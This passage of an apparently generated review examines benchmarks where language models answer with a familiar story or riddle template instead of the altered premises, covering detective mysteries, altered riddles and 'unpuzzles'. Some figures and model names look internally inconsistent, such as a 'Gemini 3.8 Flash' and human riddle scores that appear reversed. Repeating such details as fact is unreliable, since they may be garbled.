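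Rakshit and colleagues also asked people to re-mark 840 of the models' free-text answers. In 191 cases, or 22.7%, at least four out of five raters accepted an answer that the original study had marked wrong. The reverse happened in 54 cases. One of the answers the researchers considered wrongly marked was that the text gave too little information to tell whether Molly had hugged John. Two later models, o1-mini and GPT-5, matched the answer key on every question, so a capable model can apparently work out which reading the examiner wants.

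The same objection applies to the Agatha puzzle, because "killed" and "everyone" can be read in their everyday senses. An experimenter can reduce the ambiguity by stating that people may act on themselves and that "everyone" includes the person who hates. If the errors persist, ambiguity is a weaker explanation. It also helps to give people the same questions, because an answer that most careful readers give is poor evidence of a fault specific to models.

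Applying a logical rule too rigidly can also count as an error. *RULEBREAKERS* (Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao, 2025) gives models premises such as "Anne is either in Stockholm or somewhere in Sweden" and "Anne is not in Sweden." The rule "P or Q, not Q, therefore P" yields the conclusion that Anne is in Stockholm, which people usually reject because they know Stockholm is in Sweden. The matched version replaces Sweden with another country, such as Germany, so the conclusion is acceptable. A model gets credit for a pair only if it rejects the conclusion in the first version and accepts it in the second.

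The best of seven models, Llama 3 8B, got 61% of the pairs right. Gemma 2 27B got 7%, and GPT-4o did worse than the much smaller Phi-3-mini, which got 21%. Gemma and GPT-4o accepted every conclusion in the ordinary versions and most of the absurd ones too. The six models whose probabilities Chan and colleagues could inspect were, on average, less confident when accepting an absurd conclusion than a sensible one, so their probabilities reflected some difference that didn't show in their answers.

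Whether accepting the absurd conclusion is a mistake depends on the standard. Some of the prompts asked whether the premises "entail" the conclusion, and in classical logic they do. Adding the geography makes the premises contradict each other, but the conclusion still follows. Chan and colleagues instead judged answers by what informed people normally infer. *RULEBREAKERS* therefore scores a model as correct when it uses outside knowledge to reject a formally valid conclusion, but using outside knowledge that way in the Agatha puzzle leads to the wrong suspect. Tests of story effects also need a standard, so the experimenter has to tell the solver whether to rely on the stated rules alone.

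### Direct evidence on genre

A brief literature search found no experiment that changes only the genre, keeps the rules fixed and checks whether errors shift towards the answer expected in that genre, though one may exist. The closest experiments each lack part of this design.

*Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (Es-sebbani, Marquer and colleagues, 2026) compares plain and story versions of problems with the same logic. Each problem is a set of conditions of the form "at least one of these two statements is true", and the model being tested must decide whether all the conditions can be true together. For the plain versions, a program turns each condition into a standard sentence, such as one about who is on the red or blue team. For the story versions, a language model writes a short paragraph for each condition in the style of a detective, spy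 or heist story, using statements such as "the butler is innocent". On the first attempt, an automatic check confirmed that 95.4% of the conditions had kept their meaning.

The question is whether the conditions are compatible, and the detective genre suggests no answer to that. Lower accuracy on the detective versions than on the plain ones therefore would not show that an expected culprit had drawn models away from the right answer. The story versions are also longer, which could itself make them harder. Comparing detective stories with spy and heist stories would be fairer, since a language model wrote all three kinds, but it still could not show whether the detective genre helps when its usual answer is right and hurts when that answer is wrong.

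*StoryCoder* (2026) changes the genre more deliberately, but the task is programming. Models chose genres and retold programming problems as stories in them. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1-mini often chose fantasy adventures, while Claude 3.5 Haiku tended to choose mathematical mysteries. The researchers then substituted genres from a list of 20 unsuitable administrative, legal or memorial ones, and found that models performed best with genres that suited the task. Genre can therefore affect how well a model solves a problem. But a fantasy quest doesn't suggest a particular answer to a programming problem, so the result doesn't show a genre drawing a model towards a specific wrong answer.

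## How models name culprits in detective stories

Detective fiction seems like the best place to look for an effect of genre on reasoning, because it has strong conventions and every story has an official answer. A reader can reach that answer by using the clues to work out who could have committed the crime, or by asking whom an author would choose. Most tests count only how often a model names the right culprit, so a model can score well by knowing how such books usually go, and may score badly only because it lost track of an alibi.

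### Four readers of the same story

Wagner, Keydar and Abend (2026), in *The Challenge and Reward of Fair Play in Narrative*, offer a way to keep clues and genre knowledge apart. They treat a reader as a function that takes the story so far and returns a probability for each suspect. One suspect is the true culprit, and at least one other is a *distractor*, an innocent character whom the author makes look guilty. Their ideal readers differ in what they know and how well they use it:

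| Reader | What the reader uses | Probability given to the true culprit before the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Gullible | the most obvious clues, at face value | falls as the distractor looks guiltier |
| Brilliant | all the clues, in the best possible way | rises as clues accumulate |
| Experienced | the clues, plus patterns from earlier stories | usually between the gullible and know-it-all readers |
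| Know-it-all | the text, plus full knowledge of how this author produces stories | rises, perhaps faster than the brilliant reader's |

When the author has only introduced the suspects, every reader gives each of them about the same probability of guilt, or roughly 25% if there are four. Once the detective names the culprit, every reader gives that person nearly 100%.

The brilliant reader estimates how likely a suspect is to be guilty given the clues so far, while the know-it-all reader estimates how likely the author is to make that suspect guilty in the end, given all the text so far, including its style. Even the know-it-all reader can be unsure. Charles Dickens died before he finished *The Mystery of Edwin Drood*, and someone who knew everything about how he wrote could still only give odds on the ending.

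Agatha Christie's *The Murder of Roger Ackroyd* (1926) shows how much the readers' conclusions can differ. The killer is Dr Sheppard, who narrates the book and assists the detective, Hercule Poirot. He used a dictaphone, an early recording machine, to fake an alibi. The gullible reader accepts the alibi and suspects Ackroyd's stepson, Ralph Paton, who needed money and has disappeared. The brilliant reader asks why someone moved a chair and works out that the chair hid the dictaphone.

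An experienced reader in 1926 had another reason to overlook Sheppard, because he was the narrator, and in many earlier detective stories the narrator was the detective's loyal friend. As with Aunt Agatha, the reader could rule him out because of his role in the story, before considering any evidence.

### Predicting the author and solving the case

Suppose the clues in a novel leave a nephew and a doctor equally likely to have poisoned an old man. The police arrest the nephew in chapter three, and 200 pages remain. A reader who knows that authors seldom let the first arrest stand will bet on the doctor, and the bet is a good one. In odds:

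> odds on the doctor = odds from the clues × P(early arrest of the nephew if the author chose the doctor) / P(early arrest of the nephew if the author chose the nephew)

In a detective story where either the nephew or the doctor is guilty, each might start with a 50% chance of being the culprit. If writers have the police arrest the nephew nine times as often when he is innocent as when he is guilty, his arrest raises the probability that the doctor did it to 90%.

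All of that increase comes from authors' habits. Within the story, nobody arranged the arrest to surprise a reader, and if the police had sound reasons for it, the arrest counts slightly against the nephew. A detective in the story also can't see how many pages are left. The same expectation can therefore help a reader guess what the last chapter will reveal, but it has no bearing on what the facts of the case establish, which is all that matters in a logic puzzle.

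Wagner and colleagues simulated the gullible reader by telling OpenAI's o3-mini to treat the events as real, ignore what the writer might want and estimate the most likely truth, however boring. They simulated the experienced reader by asking Google's Gemini 3 Flash whom the end of the story would reveal as guilty. The study doesn't isolate a narrative prior, because the two readers were different models and the experienced one received extra information. A better test would put both questions to one model about the same text, since the difference between its answers would show how much it attributes to authors.

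The researchers also prove that a story with informative clues can strongly surprise only a reader who uses those clues badly. They measure how uninformed a reader is in units of information. In the simplest case, where the know-it-all reader is already certain, the measure is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reader gives the true culprit. With four suspects and logarithms to base 2, a reader with no idea is at 2 bits. Suppose the gullible reader gives the culprit 10%, which is 3.3 bits, and the brilliant reader gives 71%, which is 0.5 bits. The gullible reader is then 1.3 bits worse off than someone who knows nothing, and the clues have told the brilliant reader 1.5 bits. The theorem, which holds on average over an author's stories, is:

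> how far a reader is misled + what the clues tell the brilliant reader ≤ the gap between the two readers

In the example, both sides equal 2.8. A reader who used the clues as well as the brilliant reader does would have no gap and so could not be misled. One person can still find an ending both surprising and logical, because the solution makes them reinterpret the clues.

A wrong guess halfway through a good detective story is often the one the author meant readers to make, so a model that suspects Ralph Paton in the middle of *The Murder of Roger Ackroyd* may be following the visible clues rather than patterns from other novels.

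### Generated stories with predictable culprits

To test their framework, Wagner and colleagues had 14 language models write 25-paragraph detective stories and analyzed about ten from each model. They estimated the know-it-all reader's suspicions by having each model continue its own unfinished story several times and counting how often each suspect turned out to be guilty. The experienced reader, Gemini 3 Flash, read up to nine other stories by the same model before the new one.

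A reader's accuracy is the share of paragraphs after which the reader's top suspect is the true culprit. The researchers subtract the gullible reader's accuracy from this to get the reader's margin. On a 25-paragraph story, a margin of 0.2 means the reader had the right suspect on top for five more paragraphs than the gullible reader did.

On stories by Gemini 1.5 Pro, an older Google model, the experienced reader reached a margin of 0.308 after seeing nine earlier stories, while the know-it-all reader reached 0.234. No reader can beat the know-it-all reader on average, so the excess must be due to sampling error. For this model, the researchers estimated the know-it-all reader's margin from only five continuations at each point. They interpret the result as a sign of *mode collapse*, in which a model keeps producing nearly the same output. The culprit was named Blackwood in nine of the ten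 stories, so a reader who had seen the others might pick the culprit regardless of the clues.

The figures support a weaker conclusion than that. The experienced reader already had a margin of 0.241 with no earlier stories. Nine stories added 0.067, which is less than two paragraphs added. The experienced reader's instructions may explain much of the rest, because they stated that a language model had written the story and that the clues would point to a distractor until the end. A reader who knows this can find the person the clues favour and choose somebody else. The name may also have identified the culprit less clearly than it seems, because the victim was a Blackwood in all ten stories, and in a family murder several suspects could share the name.

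The estimates for Gemini 2.5 Pro depend too much on the choice of stories to show which model's plots are the most predictable. Over ten of its stories, reading nine earlier ones raised the experienced reader's margin from 0.134 to 0.426. On the five stories that human volunteers also read, the margin rose only from 0.401 to 0.426.

Knowing how a source produces its stories can evidently help a reader name the culprit. This narrative prior raises accuracy, and a test that uses generated mysteries may reward it without anyone noticing. It is narrower than a genre expectation because it may concern only one model's habits.

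### The man with the twisted lip

In the same study, story expectations seem to have hurt human readers in one case. Twenty people read stories one paragraph at a time and, after each paragraph, picked the most likely culprit from four suspects. Six of the stories were about Sherlock Holmes and five about Poirot. On Arthur Conan Doyle's "The Man with the Twisted Lip", the human readers did worse than the simulated gullible reader. Wagner and colleagues suggest that people may have expected a twist and discounted the obvious suspect.

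The answer key suggests another explanation. In Doyle's story, a respectable man named Neville St. Clair disappears, and the police arrest Hugh Boone, a beggar, on suspicion of killing him. Holmes discovers that Boone is St. Clair in disguise and that nobody is dead. The study's key gives Boone as the culprit, which is the answer a reader would choose if they believed the beggar was a murderer, and lists St. Clair as one of the distractors. A volunteer who saw through the disguise and chose St. Clair would therefore have scored nothing.

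The Poirot story "The Disappearance of Mr. Davenheim" has nearly the same plot. A banker vanishes and turns out to be hiding in prison as a petty thief called Billy Kellett. This time the answer key lists the missing man as correct and his disguise as a distractor, so the scoring rewards opposite choices in two stories with the same solution.

In both plots the apparent victim is behind the crime, as in the Aunt Agatha puzzle. A reader who assumes that victims are never culprits would score better under the answer key to Doyle's story and worse under the key to Christie's. Counting how many of the volunteers' wrong guesses were St. Clair would help show whether they expected some twist or worked out this one. o3-mini may also not have been easily misled here, since Doyle's stories are widely available online and the model may have memorized the ending.

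### Means, motive and opportunity

Early benchmarks presented mysteries as multiple-choice questions. True Detective, which Maksym Del and Mark Fishel published in 2023, uses puzzles of about 1,200 words from a website. According to Leelawat and Griffin's *Watson & Holmes* (2026), people on the site solved 40% to 60% of the puzzles, and GPT-4 solved 38%. DetectBench, from 2024, has about 4,000 questions on much shorter scenarios. People answered 74% correctly, and the best-performing model, GPT-4 with a specially written prompt, answered 62% correctly.

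Such scores show that GPT-4 was mediocre at identifying culprits, but not whether it favoured the kind of person who is usually guilty in fiction. Testing that would require counting how many of its wrong answers named such a person.

Newer models do much better on the same puzzles. *AbductionBench* (Salimi, Doagoye Tehrani and colleagues, 2026) combines 27 datasets on abduction, including True Detective, and tests eight language models plus Jev, a decision system that is not a language model. On 50 True Detective cases with one correct option, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored about 73%. The average over all systems was about 41%, because the small models did far worse. The puzzles have been online for years, so part of the improvement could come from memorization.

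MuSR, which Zayne Sprague and colleagues published in 2024, includes murder mysteries with two suspects and an explicit rule that the murderer is the one who had the means, the motive and the opportunity. In an invented case of the same kind, someone stabs a clockmaker, Mr Orme, with an engraving tool in his workshop at nine in the evening. The suspects are his brother-in-law, Felix, and his apprentice, Nora.

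| | Felix | Nora |
|---|---|---|
| Means | owns a set of engraving tools | uses the workshop's tools every day |
| Motive | owes Orme a large sum | Orme was about to report her for forgery |
| Opportunity | a conductor checked his ticket on a distant train at nine | has a key, and a neighbour saw her go in at ten to nine |

Nora meets all three conditions and Felix meets only two, so Nora is the culprit. Some steps need ordinary knowledge, such as that a man on a train can't be in a workshop. If the story adds that Felix has a cruel laugh and smiled through the funeral, he sounds like a villain, but these details have no bearing on where he was at nine o'clock.

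A model that adds up sinister details will choose Felix, and so will a model that overlooks his train alibi. With only two suspects, the wrong answer doesn't reveal which error the model made. A second version of the story can separate the causes by putting Nora on the train, giving Felix the key, and having the neighbour see him instead. Felix is now the correct answer, although his laugh and smile haven't changed. A model that relies on sinister details will name him in both versions and get one right, while a model that tends to overlook alibis should make mistakes in both.

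A model that follows the pattern of a twist ending would instead tend to name Nora in both versions, because she seems harmless. In detective fiction, the character who seems villainous may be guilty or a decoy, so either wrong answer could be explained afterwards by appealing to the genre. Researchers testing the genre's influence therefore have to state in advance which suspect the template predicts.

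### Remembering the book

WhoDunIt, the benchmark that changes characters' names, consists of published mysteries. Gupta (2025) drew the stories from more than 500 mystery and detective titles on Project Gutenberg, a library of out-of-copyright books, and assumed that models had probably already learned from both the stories and commentary on them.

He tested each story in five versions. One kept the original names, one swapped all of them, and the other three used the names of *Harry Potter* characters, Hollywood stars or Bollywood stars. Each model answered ten times per version and prompt, and he scored its most frequent answer. GPT-4 Turbo named the right culprit in 83.5% of cases, GPT-4o in 82.7% and the smaller GPT-4o mini in 74.1%.

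Swapping all the names lowered accuracy. The effect of famous names is less clear because the paper is inconsistent. According to the abstract, widely recognised names in particular reduced accuracy, but according to the results section, accuracy rose for the *Harry Potter*, Hollywood and Bollywood versions. Leelawat and Griffin, describing the same benchmark, report that substituting names lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by about 1% to 3%.

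A small loss doesn't show that the models solved the cases. A famous novel is still easy to recognise when its characters have the names of film stars, because the house, the weapon and the order of events are the same. More seriously, the models may have read the solution, since Gupta asks for the culprit after the model has read the story and describes no step that removes the ending. His examples from the dataset include the scene in which Holmes exposes James Windibank, the villain of "A Case of Identity". A model can name the culprit from such a scene with good reading comprehension and very little deduction. GPT-4o mini made more errors on longer books, as one would expect from a weaker model that loses details in a long text, so the errors aren't evidence of a narrative prior either.

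Renaming characters can still be informative if the experimenter looks at the wrong answers. Suppose the names in "A Case of Identity" are swapped, so that Windibank's name now belongs to an innocent man. A model that answers from memory would give "Windibank", a recognisable mistake that an overall accuracy figure would hide. This mistake would reveal memory of one story rather than an expectation about the genre, because swapping names leaves every character's role unchanged, including the stepfather's.

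### Good answers before most of the clues

Leelawat and Griffin avoided the memory problem by using a board game. *Watson & Holmes* comes with printed mysteries that players can attempt only once, and its publisher doesn't put the texts online. They used 11 cases with 37 questions. Each case starts with an introduction, and the player then reads about 15 short texts in any order, each about a place such as a surgery. The player answers all of the case's questions after the introduction and again after each text. GPT-4.1 marked the answers from 0 to 3, and it agreed with human markers about as often as they agreed with each other.

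The questions often require more than a name. In the game's tutorial case, one question is how exactly John Bont died. The poison was strychnine, injected with a syringe. Bont had foam around his mouth, which suggests poison, and a puncture wound in his chest. Someone had also recently bought strychnine and a medical kit. A reader of detective stories may assume the poison was in a cup of tea, but strychnine is too bitter to drink unnoticed. A question like this can show whether a solver settled for the familiar poisoned drink.

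Five computer science students and the models played all the cases. The table shows the average mark over all stages of a case and the mark at the end.

| Solver | Average over the whole case | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| o3-pro | 1.81 | 2.46 |
| GPT-5 | 1.79 | 2.41 |
| Best human player | 1.29 | 2.30 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.05 | 1.86 |
| Average human player | 1.02 | 1.83 |

GPT-5 led the best student by 0.50 over the whole case but by only 0.11 at the end, so most of its advantage came earlier, while evidence was still missing. It was already ahead of the average student after the introduction, before either had visited any places.

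Prior expectations count most when there is little evidence, so knowledge of Sherlock Holmes plots would help here. The lead after the introduction was also larger on questions that needed more induction, meaning generalisation from earlier cases, and a narrative prior is one such generalisation. Leelawat and Griffin interpret the lead differently. In the answers, they found bold leaps that combined several slight clues people easily miss, which would be skilful use of the text. Their data aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, and the ratings of how much induction each question needed came from GPT-5 itself. Testing cases whose solutions go against the usual Holmes plot would help, because a model relying on plot knowledge should then make confident early mistakes.

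The comparison with people is also rough, because only five people played and the slower players did better. A student who took 75 minutes per case scored about 0.60 more, on average, than one who took 50. The researchers estimate that GPT-5 was at the 98th percentile of such players, with a 95% interval starting at the 86th.

The models' scores fell relative to the students' on longer cases, even though the longest had only about 4,000 words. Length is a simpler explanation than genre for some of the failures on novels and other long mysteries, and it predicts different errors. A model that misses a detail because the text is long should miss it whether or not the detail incriminates a stock culprit such as a butler.

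### Sticking to an early suspect

One of the datasets that Salimi and colleagues use tests whether models revise an early guess when the evidence changes, though its subject is computer crime. The model receives evidence about a cyberattack in four to six batches and names the group responsible after each one. The models rarely changed their first answer.

GPT-4 behaved similarly in the Agatha conversation, where it kept returning to the butler as the culprit. In both tests the model could see its earlier answers. In *Watson & Holmes* it could not, because Leelawat and Griffin started afresh at each stage and showed the model only the evidence. Models might keep naming the same suspect mainly because they have already named one, but the studies differ in too many other ways to establish this. For example, the researchers in the cyberattack test switched off thinking mode, or reduced it to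 a minimum for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

A model's first choice of culprit may come from a familiar story pattern, a striking clue or a guess, so sticking with that choice doesn't necessarily reflect a narrative prior. The first suspect may also be the right one. To test whether genre makes models less likely to revise an early answer, researchers could present the same evidence once as a detective story and once as a plain report, then compare how often the model changes its answer.

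### The right name for the wrong reasons

Scoring a model's argument as well as the culprit it names better shows how the model solved the case. *Honkaku Bench* does this with 70 unpublished mysteries from a private competition for college students. *Honkaku* is a Japanese tradition of detective fiction in which the reader gets every clue needed for the solution. The competition's marking scheme gives points for motive, method, key clues and the steps that connect them.

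Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, did best, mostly or completely solving 24 of the 70 cases (34.3%). GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 each solved about 10%. No model solved more than 20% perfectly. It is hard to say how poor these results are, because Opus 4.8 marked the answers, including its own, and the benchmark's report gives no scores for the students in the competition.

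A model can name the right culprit and still get most of the solution wrong. In "RPG JUMP", a spell regularly moves every player of a game to the nearest other temple on a map. A clue says that a player at temple 106 is equally likely to arrive at any of three particular temples. Opus measured distance in a straight line and wrote that it had verified its model. Fable inferred from the title that players move in four directions, as in role-playing games, so it counted distance in steps along the grid. Only this measure makes the three temples equally near. Both models named the right killer, but Fable scored 16 out of 18 and Opus scored 1.

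Fable succeeded partly because it knew the genre conventions of games. The story didn't define "nearest", so Fable used the meaning suggested by convention, which the clue about temple 106 confirmed. This use of an expectation is legitimate because the evidence could test it. A model that clears a victim because victims are never culprits doesn't check its expectation against the evidence.

Fable went wrong in another case, about drawing balls at random. It misread a hand gesture as the number 12, built a consistent system on that reading and wrote a program that confirmed the system met every constraint Fable had identified. It scored 5 out of 19. Nothing in the published account suggests that a familiar plot caused the error.

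In *Honkaku Bench*, missed clues explained at most two failures per model, while faulty deductions and wrong conclusions explained most of the rest. Access to tools, such as running code, raised the average mark but not the number of solved cases. The report describes models that commit to the first consistent story they find, where "story" means any coherent explanation, original or clichéd. These failures are as consistent with a genre effect as with ordinary bad reasoning, because a solver with a strong narrative prior would also notice the clues but give them too little weight. Counting template answers to the original cases and to neutral rewordings of them would help distinguish the two.

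## Altered riddles and puzzles: answering the familiar version

Riddles suit this kind of test better than detective stories do. A famous riddle has one stock answer, so a researcher can change a detail to make that answer wrong or unnecessary, then count how often solvers still give it. Most riddles are also only two or three lines long, so the length of the text can't explain the mistakes.

### The cowboy who leaves on Monday

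In an old riddle, a cowboy reaches a town on Friday, spends three days there and leaves on Friday. The listener has to explain how this is possible. Three days after Friday is Monday, so the story seems contradictory until the listener realises that Friday is the horse's name.

Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026), in *The Riddle Riddle*, have the cowboy ride out on Monday instead. Friday plus three days is Monday, so there is no longer anything to explain. A model can still go wrong, probably in this way:

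1. The cowboy, the days of the week and the closing "How is this possible?" resemble riddles that the model met in training, often together with their answers.
2. In almost all of those riddles the plain reading fails and the solution depends on an unusual meaning, so the model looks for one.
3. The famous version supplies it: Friday is the horse.
4. Nothing in the altered text contradicts this, since a man can ride a horse named Friday and leave on a Monday. The model gives the answer without having checked whether the plain reading already works.

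This sequence is a reconstruction. The researchers recorded answers and one-sentence explanations, which don't show how a model arrived at them.

Unlike naming the butler as Aunt Agatha's killer, saying that the cowboy's horse is named Friday doesn't contradict the premises. It is a poor answer to "How is this possible?" because it adds a fact that the story doesn't need, so the mistake is one of abduction. Other altered riddles do rule out the old answer. In the original version of one, a trapped person must choose between a burning room, an assassin and a lion that hasn't eaten for three years, and the lion is the safe choice because it must be dead. The altered version replaces the fire with an empty room and the three years with three days, so anyone who still chooses the lion has disregarded both changes.

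### Thirty riddles without their tricks

Fascendini and colleagues collected 30 riddles from the internet and rewrote each one so that a literal answer was enough. In the version of the cowboy riddle they tested, he arrives on Sunday, stays one night and leaves on Monday. Nine models answered all 60 items ten times in separate requests, giving 5,400 responses. The prompt asked for one definitive answer and a one-sentence explanation. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the responses and noted whether each used a trick or took the words literally. A person independently graded 240 of them and mostly agreed.

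The researchers also tested 100 adults from Princeton University's participant pool. Each answered three genuine riddles and three altered ones on paper, with no time limit.

The models got 84.9% of the genuine riddles right and 50.7% of the altered ones. People did better on the altered riddles, getting 80.5% right, compared with 50.5% of the genuine ones. The last column of the table comes from a separate memory test, in which the models tried to complete the genuine riddles.

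| Solver | Genuine riddles | Altered riddles | Riddles completed almost word for word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7% | 34.6% | 43% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0% | 86.0% | 43% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.3% | 47.0% | 30% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.3% | 46.1% | 27% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 43.3% | 30% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.0% | 39.3% | 30% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8% | 57.4% | 10% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 73.5% | 50.7% | 3% |
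| Llama 3.3 70B | 73.4% | 50.4% | 10% |
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% | not tested |

On the altered riddles, models used a trick 49.7% of the time and people 11.6%. Of the models' errors on these riddles, 90.8% were *overcorrection*, applying a trick or constraint where the question contains none. On the genuine riddles, 57.6% of people's errors came from taking the words literally, and in the rest people looked for a trick and found a wrong one.

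Gemini 3.1 Pro is a large exception, losing 10 points between the two versions while the other eight models lost between 17 and 63. Without Gemini, the average on altered riddles would be about 46%. The researchers estimate that Gemini used a trick on only 3.4% of the altered riddles, compared with 77.8% for Claude Opus 4.6.

### Scoring, settings and the riddles themselves

Before collecting data, Fascendini and colleagues registered a strict marking rule that allowed one correct answer per item. This was the trick answer for most genuine riddles and the literal answer for altered ones. While marking, they found that some items had other valid answers, and their main results accept these. Under this looser rule, a model that says the horse is named Sunday gets full credit even when the cowboy leaves on Monday.

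The altered score of 50.7% therefore includes some answers that show the habit under study. Of the 49.3% of altered answers that were wrong, 90.8% used an invented trick, which is about 45% of all altered trials. Models used tricks on about 50% of altered trials, so the markers accepted a trick on roughly 5%. The models' gap is wider under the strict rule, so the change of rule did not create the result. People scored 36.7% and 77.4% under the strict rule.

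The settings may matter more. Fascendini and colleagues write that no model used thinking mode, and the prompt allowed only one sentence of explanation, so most of these models had little room for the reasoning that would show the literal reading works. The two Gemini models may have reasoned anyway, because Google's Pro models normally do so before they answer, and the researchers changed the default settings only for Qwen, where they turned thinking off. If both did reason, Gemini 2.5 Pro still scored only 47.0%.

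Some of the altered riddles also differ from their originals more than the cowboy riddle does. In one original, something has cities but no houses, forests but no trees, and water but no fish, and the answer is a map. In the altered version, it has all six, and the answer is the Earth. Almost every clause has changed, so the pair doesn't isolate the effect of a single detail.

Nine of the 30 altered riddles still end by asking how something is possible. That wording implies there is something puzzling to explain, so a cooperative reader may invent a puzzle. One riddle describes a boat that is filled with people and has more than one person on board, then asks how that can be. The expected answer is that the boat is full of people. Misleading wording can't fully explain the models' errors, because people read the same questions and seldom invented a trick.

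The comparison with people is weaker for the genuine riddles. The researchers dropped eight human trials because the participant already knew the riddle, but kept riddles that the models knew. High scores on the genuine riddles may therefore reflect memory in the models but problem-solving in people.

### What the models had memorised

Fascendini and colleagues gave each model the first 40% of genuine riddles and asked it to continue the text word for word. All nine models almost perfectly completed the riddle about an echo, which speaks without a mouth and hears without ears, but there were others that no model could complete. Models that completed more riddles also answered more of the genuine ones correctly (rank correlation 0.88).

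Memorizing a riddle helped models solve it but made them worse at solving the altered version. An increase of one standard deviation in how closely a model reproduced a riddle multiplied its odds of solving the original by 1.43 and its odds of solving the altered version by 0.76. For a model at the average score, this lowers the chance of solving the altered version from about 51% to about 44%.

So memorizing a riddle contributes to the errors, but the table suggests that it isn't enough to produce them. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro completed the same share of riddles, yet scored 34.6% and 86.0% on the altered versions. Qwen3.5 completed only one riddle almost word for word and still failed about half of the altered ones. However, the completion test can miss relevant memories. A model may have learned that the horse is called Sunday without being able to reproduce the riddle's wording,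 and Qwen3.5 closely paraphrased many riddles.

A model that does well on the familiar version of a riddle can still do badly on the altered one. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score on the genuine riddles and the worst on the altered ones. *MedEinst* (2026) found a similar pattern in medical diagnosis. It tests for the *Einstellung effect*, in which a familiar solution blocks a better one, using cases where subtle evidence counts against the typical diagnosis. Model size did not correlate meaningfully with robustness. Gemini 2.5 Pro was more accurate than weaker models on the ordinary cases, but its "bias trap rate" of 60.9% was significantly higher than theirs. Since medical cases aren't riddles, this kind of error need not depend on expectations about riddles.

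### Puzzles with the difficulty removed

Unpuzzles, the collection by Malek and colleagues at Google DeepMind that includes the chameleons, applies the same idea to 97 logic and maths puzzles. The researchers edited each puzzle as little as possible while making its answer obvious. Four people marked the responses by hand. Every model did worse on the easy versions, including those trained to reason at length. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 93.8% on the originals to 62.9% on the easy versions, o1 from 86.7% to 59.8%, DeepSeek R1 from 87.6% to 59.8% and o3 from 87.6% to 74.2%. The older Gemini 1.5 Pro fell the most, from 79.4% to 17.5%.

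These results show that longer reasoning doesn't remove the problem, although it may reduce it. In one case, o1 carried the old solution into the new puzzle. The proof for the original chameleon puzzle uses the remainder when the number of purple chameleons plus twice the number of yellow ones is divided by 3, which no meeting can change. With 13 purple and 15 yellow chameleons, the remainder is 1. If all 45 chameleons had the same colour, it would be 0, so they can never all match.

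In the easy version, 15 purple and 15 yellow chameleons can pair off and turn maroon. o1 calculated the remainder anyway, found that it didn't rule out an all-maroon island, and answered yes. The answer is correct, but o1 showed only that the obstacle in the original puzzle was absent, not that all the chameleons could turn maroon.

For eight of the models, the researchers also counted responses that included irrelevant or false material from the original puzzle. There were 38 such responses out of 97 for o1, 34 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 76 for GPT-4o. Some of these, including 22 from o1 and 20 from Gemini 2.5 Pro, copied the original solution almost exactly and gave a wrong answer. From the published counts, 32 of o1's 39 wrong answers contained traces of the original, and the share for the other models was between 73% and 91%. Ordinary bad reasoning is therefore unlikely to have caused most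 of these errors. The researchers left out o3 and R1 because those models often gave only a final answer, but they note that the two models' wrong answers usually matched the original puzzle's answer.

The retold puzzles, with football fans in place of chameleons, help show how much of the drop comes from the familiar wording. Malek and colleagues used 64 puzzles with easy-to-check answers. The table shows five of the nine models they tested.

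| Model | Original puzzle | Easy version | Easy version retold |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | 33% | 52% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72% | 55% | 66% |
| o1 | 77% | 50% | 59% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 80% | 67% | 73% |
| o3 | 73% | 75% | 80% |

Retelling recovered 19 of the 25 points that GPT-4o had lost, but only 9 of 27 for o1. o3 had lost no points on these 64 puzzles, and its 5-point gain from retelling amounts to about three puzzles.

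Malek and colleagues attribute the failures on the easy versions at least partly to memorisation, and the results on the retold versions support this explanation. But o1 still missed 41% of the retold puzzles, which were supposed to be obvious. A story about football fans who change teams whenever they meet still reads like a brainteaser, so a model could treat it as difficult and overcomplicate it. Some retold puzzles may also have been less obvious than intended. o1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash drafted them, and the researchers checked the drafts and edited some.

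### Phantom Recall

Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025), in *PHANTOM RECALL*, tested eleven models on 149 variants of 25 classic puzzles. They changed numbers or constraints so that each variant had a different answer from the original. The most accurate models on the variants were o3 (59.7%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (58.4%). GPT-4o scored 29.5%, and the five small open models scored between 22.1% and 49.7%. The paper describes accuracy on the original puzzles as near perfect but gives each model's score only for the variants, so the size of each model's drop is unclear.

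In a classic puzzle, three ants start at the corners of a triangle, and each picks a direction at random and walks along the edge. The ants avoid each other in only two of the eight possible combinations of directions, so the probability of a collision is 3/4. In the variant, all the ants "randomly pick the clockwise direction", so they never meet. Models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all answered 3/4 to this version. One response included the explanation that it was interpreting the phrase as "randomly pick a direction".

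That model read the changed words but replaced them with the familiar ones. It may have treated them as a mistake, which would be reasonable enough, because nobody can randomly pick a direction that is already fixed. People do misquote famous puzzles, and answering the puzzle they meant is often helpful. This variant is therefore a poor test of whether models follow clear premises.

The lion riddle appears here too, with lions that haven't eaten for three days. All three models chose the lions. They repeated the "3 days" correctly but claimed that the lions would be dead or at least too weak to be dangerous. A lion can easily survive three days without food, so the old answer seems to have distorted what the models said about lions. The expected answer is also questionable, because the first room is "full of fireplace of raging fires" and the researchers consider it safe because the fires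 are in fireplaces. The version by Fascendini and colleagues is fairer because it uses an empty room.

#### Error types

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues divided the models' reasoning into steps and sorted the steps into five types:

- a correct conclusion that follows from a correct premise;
- a wrong conclusion from a correct premise;
- a wrong conclusion from a wrong premise;
- a correct conclusion that a wrong premise happened to produce;
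- a restatement of a clue with no new conclusion.

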